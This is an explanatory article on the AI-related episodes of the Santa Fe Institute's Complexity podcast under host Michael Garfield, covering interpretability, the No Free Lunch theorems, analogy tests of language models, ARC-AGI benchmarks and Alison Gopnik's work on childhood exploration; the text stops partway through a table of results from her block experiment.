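# Michael Garfield's Santa Fe Institute Complexity podcast episodes on artificial intelligence

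## The podcast, and two episodes on what machine learning can tell science

The Santa Fe Institute (SFI) is a non-profit research centre in Santa Fe, New Mexico, for complexity science, the study of systems such as ant colonies and stock markets, whose many interacting parts produce behaviour that the parts do not show alone. The Transmitter (2025), introducing an interview with the institute's president, David Krakauer, called complexity science the common thread in the institute's work on societies, economies, brains, machines and evolution. Michael Garfield produced the institute's podcast, *Complexity*, from October 2019 to June 2023 and hosted nearly every episode.

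Garfield told his own story in the last episode, Santa Fe Institute's *Michael Garfield & David Krakauer on Evolution, Information, and Jurassic Park*. He first read about the institute at eleven, in a Michael Crichton novel. He studied ecology and evolution, worked as a scientific illustrator and did some graduate work in integral theory. As an undergraduate at the University of Kansas, he read a paper on the evolution of syntax and decided that its mathematics also fitted the origins of multicellular life and of complex societies. In 2005 he looked for a graduate programme to pursue this, but every adviser told him the project was too big for a student, and SFI had no place for him either. He spent the next thirteen years on other work, including his own podcast, *Future Fossils*. He interviewed Krakauer on it, which led to a part in SFI's InterPlanetary Festival and then, in 2018, to a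 job at SFI. He still asks guests about evolution, and about where one individual stops and a larger one begins.

After he left, SFI continued the podcast with other hosts, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the institute, co-hosted a 2024 season on intelligence. The table lists the episodes from Garfield's time as host that relate to AI. The release dates come from the podcast's feed, Santa Fe Institute's *COMPLEXITY*, and the subjects are based on the show notes in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast COMPLEXITY*.

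| No. | Guest | Released | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | David Krakauer | 9 October 2019 | Complexity science and machine learning as new kinds of science |
| 3 | Sabine Hauert | 16 October 2019 | Swarms of simple robots |
| 14 | W. Brian Arthur (part 2) | 15 January 2020 | Technology as evolution; AI in work and finance |
| 21 | Melanie Mitchell | 5 March 2020 | What AI researchers still do not know |
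| 45 | David Wolpert | 14 October 2020 | The No Free Lunch theorems |
| 79 | Bryant Walker Smith | 11 March 2022 | Law and ethics of automated driving |
| 87 | Sara Walker | 2 July 2022 | The physics of life; intelligence on the scale of a planet |
| 90 | Caleb Scharf | 19 August 2022 | The information that humans store outside their bodies |
| 95, 96 | John Krakauer | 11 and 23 November 2022 | How to study brains; learning, curiosity and consciousness |
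| 98 | Ricard Solé | 22 December 2022 | "Liquid" and "solid" brains |
| 99 | Alison Gopnik | 11 January 2023 | Childhood, care and machine learning |
| 106 | Garfield himself, with David Krakauer as host | 30 June 2023 | Farewell, with extracts from nine earlier conversations |

### Krakauer on prediction and explanation

In the opening episode Garfield came to machine learning by way of religion. The ancient world had its temple religion and also its mystics in the wilderness, he said, and he saw a modern version of that division in the relationship between complexity science and machine learning, which he had heard Krakauer call sibling disciplines. (Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program fits itself to data, where older programs followed rules that people wrote out.)

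Krakauer answered that science does well with very regular things, such as crystals, and with very random things, such as gases. SFI studies the complex systems in between, and he said two approaches to these have developed. Machine learning puts all the complexity into a big model such as a deep neural network, a program made of many layers of simple units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units until the outputs fit the data. The predictions can be very precise, but Krakauer called them "completely opaque". Complexity science looks for the right scale at which to describe a system and for the basic mechanism behind what we observe. It predicts less well but explains more. Krakauer compared the two approaches to Cain and Abel, and said that this time the brothers would have to get along.

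Anyone with a copy of a network can read every connection strength in it, so the opacity doesn't come from secrecy. The largest networks have billions of connections, and the strength of a single one means very little by itself. Krakauer made a similar point about genomics in an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, quoted by Mind Matters (2020). He wrote that studies can link the origin of diseases to thousands of potentially important factors, and that the resulting predictions can't be interpreted.

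His answer to Garfield mixes two claims that don't depend on each other. The first is that people cannot work out how a network reached its answer. The second is that the network predicts without grasping why things happen, which is roughly what "understanding" means in these conversations, though the guests dispute what it requires. In 2019 Krakauer was talking mostly about what people can understand. Three years later he turned to what machines understand, and *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) sets out the debate over whether such models understand the language they produce. A large language model is a neural network that learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next; the models behind ChatGPT are the best-known examples.

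Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey of researchers in natural-language processing, the part of computing that deals with human language. Respondents were asked whether they agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 respondents, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. The statement was about what is possible in principle, so the 49% were rejecting much more than the claim that the models of the time understood language. The figures are four years old and shouldn't be taken as current opinion.

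The most useful part of the paper is probably a small example about a language model called BERT. One test gave BERT an argument and two statements, and asked it to pick the statement that fit the argument. One argument was that felons should be allowed to vote and that a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The two statements were that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. BERT did nearly as well as people on the test. Then a research group noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not," helped to predict the right answer. When the group altered the test to remove this cue, BERT's score fell to about the level of random guessing.

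This is evidence against BERT's understanding, but it is also weak evidence against "completely opaque", since the researchers found out how the model was getting its answers without examining its internals. Mitchell and Krakauer add that a much larger model can pick up correlations far subtler than the word "not", so it might reach near-perfect scores on any test without humanlike understanding. If they are right, test scores alone cannot settle the dispute, and researchers also have to study the model's internals.

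Humanlike understanding, as they use the term, means compact models that need little data and make causes plain, which is close to what Krakauer had credited to complexity science. Their example is the move from Ptolemy's epicycles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's gravity. Their conclusion is more generous to machines than the Cain and Abel story might suggest. They write that machines may have "new modes of understanding" suited to problems with enormous stores of recorded knowledge, while human understanding suits problems with little data and strong causal mechanisms. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that the survey neither defines understanding nor offers a way to evaluate it. The criticism is fair, because the claim about "new modes" is hard to dispute without a definition.

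Interpretability researchers look inside a trained network to work out what computation it carries out. Krakauer discussed some of their results in a paper with Mitchell and the neuroscientist John Krakauer, the guest of episodes 95 and 96. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes OthelloGPT, a network trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, but Krakauer and his colleagues are cautious about this result. Another group concluded that the supposed board model was a large "bag of heuristics", or separate rules of thumb. Krakauer and his colleagues also consider the evidence that the representation drives the network's predictions weak, although they call it "causally relevant" a few lines earlier. They are more persuaded by Guth and Ménard's work on a kind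 of image-processing network, which found that the statistics of the connection strengths change form at the same point where the network's error peaks before falling again. Researchers can measure this reorganisation and tie it to better performance, so it provides part of an explanation.

The strongest support for Krakauer's old view comes from people who build these systems. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced the steps inside one of its language models. As Krakauer and colleagues quote them, they found massive complexity behind even simple responses, and a mechanism that one could describe faithfully only with "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". "Completely opaque" was therefore too strong, since a black box offers no graph of causes. But a graph too big to take in explains little to a human reader, and the narrower claim that nobody has yet compressed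 the workings of a large model into a short account has held up. In August 2026 Mitchell was still discussing the challenge of interpreting these systems, on Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why*.

The 2025 paper's argument also centres on compression. AI researchers often say that an ability "emerges" when it appears suddenly in larger models. In one test of three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion connection strengths got 1% right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Some of these jumps become smooth improvement under a more continuous measure of success. Krakauer and colleagues object to the word for a different reason. In physics, a property is emergent when a short description at a higher level can replace a long one at a lower level. For example, an engineer can describe the flow of water by its pressure and total mass without tracking the molecules. A jump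 in a score doesn't show this kind of emergence until someone finds the matching change inside the network.

They then separate capability from intelligence. A calculator is very capable, but it cannot connect one of its methods to another by analogy or adapt a rule to a new purpose. They define intelligence as doing more with less, as when a mathematician handles many problems with a few ideas. They argue that language models do "more with more". They add that a person can apply a spoken rule within minutes, while a monkey needs long trial and error to reach the same pattern of brain activity. They say nobody has shown that instructions can reorganise a language model in this way. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that models pick up new tasks from instructions and examples in a prompt, but what happens inside the models when they do is still an open question.

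Mitchell's 2026 conversation also covered recent AI-assisted breakthroughs in mathematics. These challenge the calculator comparison, because mathematics was the paper's example of work that takes more than a large collection of calculators, but they do not refute it on its own terms. Krakauer and colleagues define intelligence as solving problems with few resources, so a proof that took vast computation would still count as capability rather than intelligence, however hard the problem. Because almost no result could disprove the thesis, it is a poor guide to what such systems will be able to do.

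One of Krakauer's comparisons fits badly with all this. In the farewell episode he likened the split between understanding and prediction to one within physics, where the world is fundamentally quantum but people still use classical theories for practical work. He grouped machine learning models with the classical theories. But classical mechanics, unlike a large neural network, is short as well as useful. It is also explanatory, and in 2025 he and his co-authors used it as an example of a good emergent theory.

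### Wolpert and the No Free Lunch theorems

Krakauer kept returning to this "bifurcation in science". Metacast's *EP 192 David Krakauer on Science, Complexity and AI* (2023) lists it, along with David Hume's problem of induction, among the topics of an interview he gave less than three weeks after Garfield's farewell. Hume asked in the eighteenth century what justifies inferring the future from the past. Garfield had already devoted an episode, Santa Fe Institute's *David Wolpert on The No Free Lunch Theorems*, to a mathematical version of that question.

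Wolpert is a physicist by training and a professor at SFI. InterPlanetary Festival's *David Wolpert* credits him with stacking, a machine learning technique that was instrumental in both winning entries for the Netflix competition. Garfield began with Wolpert's early plan to study creative writing, then asked what had drawn him to the theorems. It was mostly irritation. In the early days of machine learning, Wolpert said, people were claiming to prove from first principles, with no assumptions about the world, that their algorithm would outperform others. He thought this was obviously false, because no mathematics guarantees that the sun will rise tomorrow, however often it has risen before. He wrote theorems he considered rather trivial to show this, and a keynote speaker opened a conference by calling him a neanderthal. He left academia for a while, partly because of the fight.

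Garfield asked about the name "no free lunch" and traced it to nineteenth-century bars that offered free food to anyone who bought a drink. In Wolpert's version, the lunch is an algorithm that performs well, which requires an assumption about the world.

The theorem for learning goes as follows. Take a finite set of inputs, and let $F$ be the set of all functions that label each input "yes" or "no". A learning algorithm $A$ sees the correct labels for a sample $S$ of the inputs, but not for all of them, and guesses the rest. Write $\mathrm{err}(A,S,f)$ for the share of unseen inputs that it gets wrong when the true function is $f$. Then for every algorithm,

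$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} \mathrm{err}(A,S,f) = \frac{1}{2}.$$

In words: averaged over all possible functions, every algorithm does exactly as well on new cases as tossing a coin.

Three inputs, a, b and c, are enough to show why. A function labels each one yes or no, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions. Suppose the algorithm is given the labels for a and b, and both are yes. Two functions still fit, one with c as yes and one with c as no. An algorithm that continues the pattern by guessing yes is right for one of them, and so is an algorithm that breaks the pattern by guessing no. The same holds for the other three ways of labelling a and b, so any rule for guessing c is right for four of the eight functions.

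The equality extends beyond average accuracy. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the previous days as a guide. Over three days there are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Every method makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the last, so the methods differ only in which histories they predict well. According to a Santa Fe Institute news brief, one algorithm can still be slightly better than another in most circumstances if it is far worse in the rest.

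Late in the conversation, Garfield noted that there are separate theorems about inference and search, and asked what the difference implies about intelligence. Wolpert said both theorems rest on the same principle. A search algorithm looks for the highest point on a landscape it cannot see, and without some assumption about the landscape, nobody can prove that one search method is better than another. He largely left the question about intelligence unanswered.

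One of Wolpert's examples was cross-validation, the standard way to choose between two learning programs. Both are trained on part of the data and tested on the rest, and the one that does better is kept. Wolpert regards this as the scientific method in miniature. He imagined Krakauer choosing whichever of two programs better told cats from dogs in the test, while the physicist Geoffrey West, to be contrary, chose the one that did worse. By the theorem, West's choice would be the better one in as many possible worlds as Krakauer's. Wolpert admitted that it is very hard to construct a test in which West's policy wins.

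Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a good reply to this in two steps, starting with the average. Weighing all functions equally means treating every label as an independent coin toss, so the labels of a and b carry no information about the label of c. This amounts to an explicit assumption that learning is impossible, so it is no surprise that learning fails. Nobody has to make that assumption, and the problems people actually face are not spread evenly over all functions, since similar things tend to behave alike and the future tends to resemble the past.

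Their other step concerns the definition of a learning algorithm, which the theorems treat as a rule that takes in only data. Many standard methods also take in a model, a stated set of candidate functions that the user thinks worth considering. If the model in the three-input example contains just two functions, "all yes" and "all no", a method that has seen that a and b are yes picks "all yes" and predicts yes for c. Whether this is right depends on the model, which the user chose. Mathematics can guarantee that the method does as well as possible relative to whatever model it receives. With such guarantees, one can say that cross-validation is more sensible than its perverse opposite, so West is no longer on a par with Krakauer. Sterkenburg and Grünwald still fully accept one part of Wolpert's result, that any procedure that works from data alone must have a built-in bias.

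Wolpert's own position is closer to Sterkenburg and Grünwald's than to the episode's title, in which the theorems "undermine the scientific method". He told Garfield that people had misread the even average as a belief about the world, when he meant it as "a mathematical tool". He hardly needs it for his original purpose, because a proof that an algorithm works in every world is refuted if the algorithm fails in some of them. The average matters only for the stronger claim, which Wolpert has also made in print, that all learning algorithms are equivalent, and on that claim Sterkenburg and Grünwald seem to have the better argument. He came close to the stronger claim on the podcast too, when he said of the scientific method that "we can prove that it shouldn't" work. The theorems show only that nobody can prove it will work without assuming something. To conclude that it shouldn't work, one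 has to treat the even average as a belief about the world, which Wolpert had rejected half an hour earlier.

Garfield also asked where free lunches do exist. Wolpert said they exist in co-evolution, where each player's success depends on what the other does. He and his colleague William Macready could prove from first principles that some arrangements in this setting beat others. He traced the idea to early checkers programs that improved by playing against an opponent whose job was to find their weaknesses, and said that modern game-playing systems such as AlphaGo build on the same idea. Garfield asked whether two such rivals add up to a single larger individual. Wolpert said it depends on where one draws the line. If the Red Sox and the Yankees are the only teams in baseball, each can spur the other to improve. But if the pair is treated as one unit in a fixed league, No Free Lunch applies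 to it again.

The episode's practical advice is to distrust anyone who offers a mathematical proof that a self-driving car is safe whatever the world is like. Los Alamos scientist Charlie Strauss makes a similar demand of researchers in a commentary for SFI's reprint of the 1997 paper (Strauss and Balasubramanian, in *No Free Lunch*). He says many papers would never appear if researchers had to explain how they got around the theorem.

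The same demand applies to deep neural networks, and it connects Wolpert's subject to Krakauer's. Krakauer and colleagues mention that neural networks can approximate any function. That cannot be why they predict well, because being able to represent every function doesn't help in picking the right one. Their success must depend on some bias in how people build and train them that happens to suit the data. The user of a large network therefore relies on assumptions but mostly cannot say what they are, whereas a scientist who relies on a theory can usually list its assumptions and notice when one of them fails.

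With a minute left, Garfield asked how Wolpert had kept doing science for another twenty years after such a result. Wolpert said that it is turtles all the way down and that any turtle one stands on may give way, but a scientist can still study the structure near at hand: "let's take that bottom turtle as a given". Sterkenburg and Grünwald ask for much the same kind of starting assumption when they ask for a model.

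## Melanie Mitchell on what AI lacked in 2020

Melanie Mitchell studied physics and then mathematics. After college she read *Gödel, Escher, Bach* by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and persuaded him to take her on as a graduate student. He had written a kind of manifesto about how intelligence works, and her job was to turn it into a program, which became Copycat. Garfield took Copycat as his starting point in the Complexity Podcast episode *Melanie Mitchell on Artificial Intelligence*.

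Hofstadter believed that intelligence emerges from many small processes below the level of thought, which share information and compete with one another. This idea led Mitchell to complexity science. Hofstadter first wanted to test it on visual puzzles, but they were too hard for a program, so he made simpler ones from strings of letters. For example, if abcd changes to abcde, what should pqrs change to? Most people say pqrst.

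Other letter-string problems take more insight. If abc changes to abd, what does ace become? Replacing the last letter with its successor gives acf. But people tend to notice that the letters in ace are two steps apart, and they answer acg. To do this, they have to make a new concept, the successor of the successor, out of one they already have. Copycat couldn't, because it could apply the concepts its makers had given it, such as successor, predecessor and group, to a new problem but could not extend them. Mitchell told Garfield that the failures were the most interesting thing about the program, because they showed how subtle perception is.

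Metacat, the program that followed, solved the same kind of problem while keeping track of its own steps. It could describe what it was doing at a higher level and report whether it was stuck. This is a simple form of metacognition, thinking about one's own thinking or someone else's. Mitchell said AI researchers had long been interested in metacognition but that it had not reached the forefront of deep learning, partly because companies were paying for products such as face recognition and translation. Stewart Brand, a former SFI trustee, had sent in a question about how many levels of recursion are healthy, and Mitchell said she had no answer.

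### Perceptual categories and concepts

Mitchell's main diagnosis was that the AI systems of 2020 had perceptual categories but lacked concepts, a distinction from psychology. She included the systems that worked with language and the ones that had beaten people at chess and Go. A perceptual category is a class that a system can sort inputs into. For example, a network trained on photographs has perceptual categories for cats, dogs, cows and sheep because it can tell cats from the others. A concept is a mental model of a kind of thing, which a person can combine with other concepts, extend, and use to reason in new situations.

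As evidence, Mitchell said that a face-recognition network can identify Garfield in a photograph with high confidence, then identify him as Brad Pitt with equal confidence once he puts on glasses with a certain pattern on the frames. She also said that a program that has mastered one game often fails at a similar one.

The failures on altered games are better evidence than the glasses, because a concept, by definition, is supposed to carry over to new cases. The glasses show that the network relies on patterns that people ignore, but someone designed the frames to exploit its weaknesses, and a system could have a fairly good model of a face and still be fooled by them. The altered games also suggest a test that researchers can repeat on any system, in which they keep the underlying idea, change the surface and see whether performance holds up.

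Garfield also brought up driverless cars and the rare situations that nobody foresees when training them. Mitchell later answered that such cars would have to deal with pedestrians, animals and other drivers, which would take something quite different from the narrow tasks AI was good at. Seven months after the episode, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, and it has since expanded to several other American cities. Her remarks would have led most listeners to expect slower progress. But Waymo chooses and maps the areas it serves, and remote staff can advise a car that meets something unfamiliar, so rare situations still take a lot of effort to handle.

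### Bodies, societies, evolution and babies

Most of Garfield's questions offered Mitchell some natural process as a model for AI. She was usually sympathetic and rarely accepted the comparison whole.

Garfield raised the subject of embodiment, meaning a body that senses and acts on the world, through George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's book *Metaphors We Live By*. People say that a market is "up" because they have bodies that slump when they are sad, so language in zero gravity might develop different metaphors. Mitchell answered that a computer told that trees are plants and that plants need water can infer that trees need water, but whether it has the concept of a tree without ever having touched one is an open question. She said the answer depends on what people want the machine to do. Symbolic mathematics clearly needs no body. For human-level AI, she said, "I tend to think we need embodiment,"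 but added that nobody could prove it. Garfield asked whether a driverless car with enough sensors counts as embodied, and she didn't say.

Mitchell wondered whether a machine could hold a conversation and respond usefully without experiences like ours. Language models now do this all the time. AI has also gone far beyond the routine symbol manipulation she had in mind for mathematics. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's model Claude. These advances don't refute the claim about human-level AI, which also covers physical skill, but they leave far fewer abilities that might need a body.

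Garfield pointed out that infants learn almost everything in the company of other people. Mitchell agreed, saying that infants put a lot of effort into working out what others want and believe because they depend on those people emotionally. She didn't know whether an AI baby would need the same kind of upbringing, but she said that AI research neglected social and collective intelligence. When Garfield suggested that capitalism itself might be a form of AI, she replied that the word "intelligence" was not yet well enough defined to say.

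When Garfield asked about feedback, Mitchell said that deep networks use it while they learn, but once trained they mostly pass information forward from one layer to the next. People keep comparing what they expect to perceive with what they do perceive, and she thought that concepts depend on this. Today's language models are a partial exception, because each word they produce becomes part of the input for the next. Models that write out their reasoning before answering can find a mistake in it and start again, which is reminiscent of Metacat.

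She also connected metacognition to the problem of bias. Suppose a program learns from criminal records that people in certain zip codes reoffend more often. The pattern may be real, but the zip code is not necessarily the cause. Because the program has no model of causes, it may recommend harsher sentences for everyone who lives there. Mitchell said that people have biases too, but they can stop and recognise when they are relying on a stereotype.

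This is right about the mechanism but seems too optimistic about the cure. Records of reoffending often count new arrests, so a district with more police will look more criminal than it is. Even a program that could reason very well about causes would need information about how the police collected the data. Mitchell didn't claim to have settled the matter. She had just started a reading group at SFI on Judea Pearl's *The Book of Why*, and its first meeting had left her "completely confused" about causality.

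Garfield favored evolution as a model. He asked about Robin Hanson's idea that engineers might copy a human brain into a computer without understanding it, and Mitchell flatly disagreed. She said it was possible that researchers could leave their computers running overnight and wake up to an intelligence that had evolved by itself, but she would be very surprised. Programs that imitate evolution get better at a fixed task, but nobody knew how to reproduce the open-endedness of biological evolution, which has moved from single cells to bodies with organs. When Garfield suggested that AI research was retracing evolutionary history, Mitchell said "I don't think it is" and described something close to an allergy to biology in the field.

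Mitchell saw more promise in some researchers' attempts to build innate knowledge into AI systems. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has catalogued what she calls core knowledge, the ideas babies are born with or pick up very early. Babies expect objects to hold together and some events to cause others, and they distinguish things that move on their own from things that need a push. The US defence research agency DARPA was funding an attempt to give a machine the common sense of an 18-month-old.

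### Letter strings and language models

Mitchell said that progress in neural networks was levelling off and would not pick up again without some major discovery. She said the big question was whether more data and computing power would be enough or whether it would take something really new.

OpenAI announced GPT-3 less than three months later. It was a familiar kind of network on a much larger scale, with 175 billion connection strengths and a training text of more than 400 billion word fragments. The prediction of a plateau was wrong. GPT-3's implications for concepts were less clear, so psychologists tested it on Copycat's letter-string problems.

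Webb, Holyoak and Lu wrote a new set of these problems for *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) and gave them to GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each problem used one of six changes, such as replacing the last letter with its successor or removing a repeated letter. In the simple problems, the second string was another run of letters. In harder ones, the solver also had to generalise, for example from letters to numbers or to a string in reverse order. One type, which Copycat had failed to solve, required going from abcd to a string like ikmo, where the letters are two apart.

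GPT-3 did better than the average student overall, mainly because of the simple problems, and it tended to do worse on the same types of problem as the students did. It did poorly on a physical task that Webb and colleagues borrowed, in which children have to move gumballs into a bowl that is out of reach after hearing a story about a genie with a similar problem. GPT-3 could match up the elements of the two situations, but most of its plans made no mechanical sense. So it drew the analogy without the knowledge of canes and cardboard tubes needed to use it. This gives some support to Mitchell's view of embodiment, though the model is now four years old.

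The obvious objection was that GPT-3 had read similar puzzles on the internet. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, shuffled the alphabet, told GPT-3 the new order and increased the step between letters from one to two. A group of 121 students at the University of Washington did about as well on these problems as on the ordinary ones, but GPT-3 got less than 10% right on four of the six types. The exceptions were sorting and removing a repeated letter, which only require rearranging or deleting letters already there.

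Martha Lewis and Mitchell ran a larger version in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. Suppose, for example, that e and m trade places. Then m follows d and e follows l, so if abcd changes to abcm, ijkl should change to ijke. They gave the same problems to 263 people recruited online and to three OpenAI models. They also tested grids of digits with one entry missing, first with the gap in its usual place at the bottom right and then elsewhere.

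| Average accuracy | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple letter strings, all alphabets | 75% | 35% | 45% |
| Letter strings with one generalisation, all alphabets | 36% | 18% | 27% |
| Digit grids, gap at bottom right | 72% | 81% | 81% |
| Digit grids, gap elsewhere | 77% | 48% | 48% |

On the simple letter strings, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did much worse as the alphabet became stranger. The digit grids are even stronger evidence, because the models started ahead of people and lost more than 30 points when the gap moved. GPT-4 identified the gap's position every time, so its errors did not come from misreading the grid. But the second row of the table shows that human flexibility has limits too. One extra generalisation cut people's accuracy by more than half, and, like the models, they did much worse with symbols in place of letters.

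Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because the solver has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. Language models were known to be bad at that. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to look up the positions, it did about as well as people. But the version without code was instructed to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning as well, which may account for some of the improvement. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that the models could usually name the next letter in an altered alphabet when asked directly, which is hard to explain if the problem was only counting.

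Even so, the reply seriously weakened the claim that GPT-4 could not make the analogy. The model could infer the rule but needed a way to work through the steps. Hodel and West had made a related point against both sides. Adults would beat children on these problems, they argued, but nobody would conclude that children can't reason about new things.

Lewis and Mitchell left models with special training in reasoning for later work. Some of these now do well on standard analogy tests, with scores between 83% and 91% in *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), but the argument began with a high score on a standard test. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) offers a more useful comparison, between riddles that depend on a trick and versions with the trick removed. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 98.8% to 30.1% when the trick was removed, and often kept looking for a clever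 answer when the plain one was correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 97.8% to 91.1%. The brittleness Mitchell described therefore remained in a leading model in 2026, but another model of the same general kind largely avoided it, so it can't be an inherent limit of such systems.

### Puzzles and games that nobody has seen before

The best-known tests of abstraction are now the ARC-AGI series, which the AI researcher François Chollet started. In the first two generations, a solver sees a few coloured grids before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to require little beyond the core knowledge Spelke described, so that a system can't do well just by training on more text. Faisal reports that the best entry in the annual competition on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24.03% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026.

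ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is closer to Mitchell's complaint about game-playing systems. It consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. In the spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By September, a newer OpenAI model had scored 62.7% under the standard set-up and 99.9% under another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

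The last two figures differ because in the standard set-up the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while in the other it also keeps its reasoning from earlier moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in an older model, which got no further than the first level of one game under the official set-up but solved all six when it could retain its reasoning. This fits what Mitchell said about feedback, since a player that forgets why it made its last move has trouble comparing what it expected with what happened.

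ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the workings of an unfamiliar game as logical rules and made up its own shorthand to keep track of the game and plan its moves. The rules and shorthand look a lot like the temporary concepts that people can invent for a problem like ace but Copycat could not. They are also models in Mitchell's sense, since the system builds them in a new situation and reasons with them. Her 2020 evidence from games no longer applies to the best systems. These systems may still lack such concepts outside small, orderly games, as the riddles suggest for at least one model.

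The answer to Mitchell's big question is less clear. More data and computing power took neural networks much further than she expected, but the recent gains also depended on training in reasoning and on better ways to store and search past work. Small systems have made progress too. Faisal mentions a model with just 76 million connection strengths that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program by Case and Danger that uses no neural network. It combines evolutionary search with built-in core knowledge, both of which Garfield had asked about, and it solved 13.33% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, taking about 30 seconds of ordinary computing on each. That score is far below the leaders' but would have been competitive in the 2025 contest, and a person can read every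 step of the program's reasoning.

By 2025, in the paper on emergence she wrote with David and John Krakauer, Mitchell put less weight on what AI systems fail at and more on the resources they use to succeed. Results on ARC-AGI-3 are mixed on this point. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of the levels, so it learned with less experience of the games than most people did. But its near-perfect run cost about $19,000 in computing.

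## Alison Gopnik on children, care and language models

Mitchell told Garfield she didn't know whether an AI baby would need a human-like upbringing. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, has spent much of her career studying the effects of upbringing. She was the guest on the Santa Fe Institute's *Alison Gopnik on Child Development, Elderhood, Caregiving, and A.I*, which came out in January 2023, six weeks after ChatGPT's release.

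Gopnik began in philosophy, asking how people know so much about the world when only light reaches their eyes and moving air reaches their ears. She decided to study small children because they solve this problem. As a graduate student at Oxford, she divided her time between babies and philosophers. The babies struck her as disinterested seekers of truth, while the philosophers seemed spoiled and in need of women to take care of them, and she chose to work with the babies. She has also worked on AI for about twenty years, treating children as proof that a system can go out and learn about the world.

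### Why childhood is so long

Garfield asked Gopnik to explain how weird human beings are. Chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by the age of seven, she said, while people in foraging societies take until at least fifteen. Across species, a longer childhood tends to go with a bigger brain and more reliance on learning. Children may need the extra time to learn, but Gopnik thinks they also learn differently from adults. She explained the difference with the explore–exploit trade-off, an idea from computer science.

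The possible solutions to a problem can be pictured as points in a big box, with similar solutions close together. A learner starts at one point and looks for a better one. It can make small changes and keep those that help, which computer scientists call hill climbing. This finds a fairly good solution quickly, but the learner may get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse even though a much better solution lies far away. To find that solution, it has to make big jumps, most of which will land somewhere useless. The box is too large to search completely, and jumping takes time the learner could spend using what it already knows.

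Engineers usually handle this by doing the two things in order. The search starts "hot", bouncing around the box like molecules in a hot gas, and then cools until it makes only small refinements. They call the method simulated annealing, after the way metalworkers heat a metal and cool it slowly to make it stronger. Gopnik proposes that childhood is the hot phase. Noisy behaviour, wandering attention and poor planning are drawbacks for anyone who has to get things done, but they help a search. Adults do the cooler work, and they feed and protect the children, who could not otherwise risk exploring.

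Garfield suggested that human flexibility might come from the unpredictable environment of our ancestors. Gopnik thought that climate had started a cascade in which people responded to change by altering their surroundings, moving to new places and passing on discoveries, which made the next generation's world even less predictable. She also offered octopuses as a counterexample to her own theory, since they are very smart but live for only about a year and hardly have a childhood. Honeybees divide the work between individuals instead of between ages, with scouts that explore while other bees feed them. So a long childhood is one solution among several, and its link with brain size is weak evidence for the theory, since a big brain may simply take longer to grow.

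### The block experiment

Better evidence comes from an experiment that Garfield brought up himself, reported in Liquin and Gopnik's *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task* (2021). It used yellow blocks with spots or stripes, in black or white. Some were "zaffs", which made a machine show a happy face. Players saw 16 blocks, one at a time, and chose whether to put each on the machine. A zaff earned them one star (or a sticker, for children), and any other block lost them two. Putting a block aside didn't change their total, but it gave them no information.

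In one version, every block was a zaff except those with white stripes. An adult who lost two stars on a white-striped block would typically decide that all striped blocks, or all white ones, were bad and avoid them from then on. Because the adult never tried a block with black stripes or white spots again, they didn't discover the mistake. Liquin and Gopnik call this a learning trap. Of 42 adults, 10% ended with the true rule and 69% with one of the two simpler ones.

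Among 64 children aged four to seven, 70% found the true rule. That figure overstates the children's success, because the researchers had excluded another 31 children whose answers contradicted what they had seen. So they repeated the experiment with 64 new children and 45 adults, applied the same standards to everyone, and asked each player to guess what the first four blocks would do.

| | Ages 4–5 | Ages 6–7 | Adults |
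|---|---|---|---|
| Share of zaffs put on the machine | 89% | 77% | 70% |
| Estimated chance of trying a block they expected to lose on | 76% | 29% | 6% |
| Average final score, starting from 4 | 8.75 | 10.53 | 11.16 |

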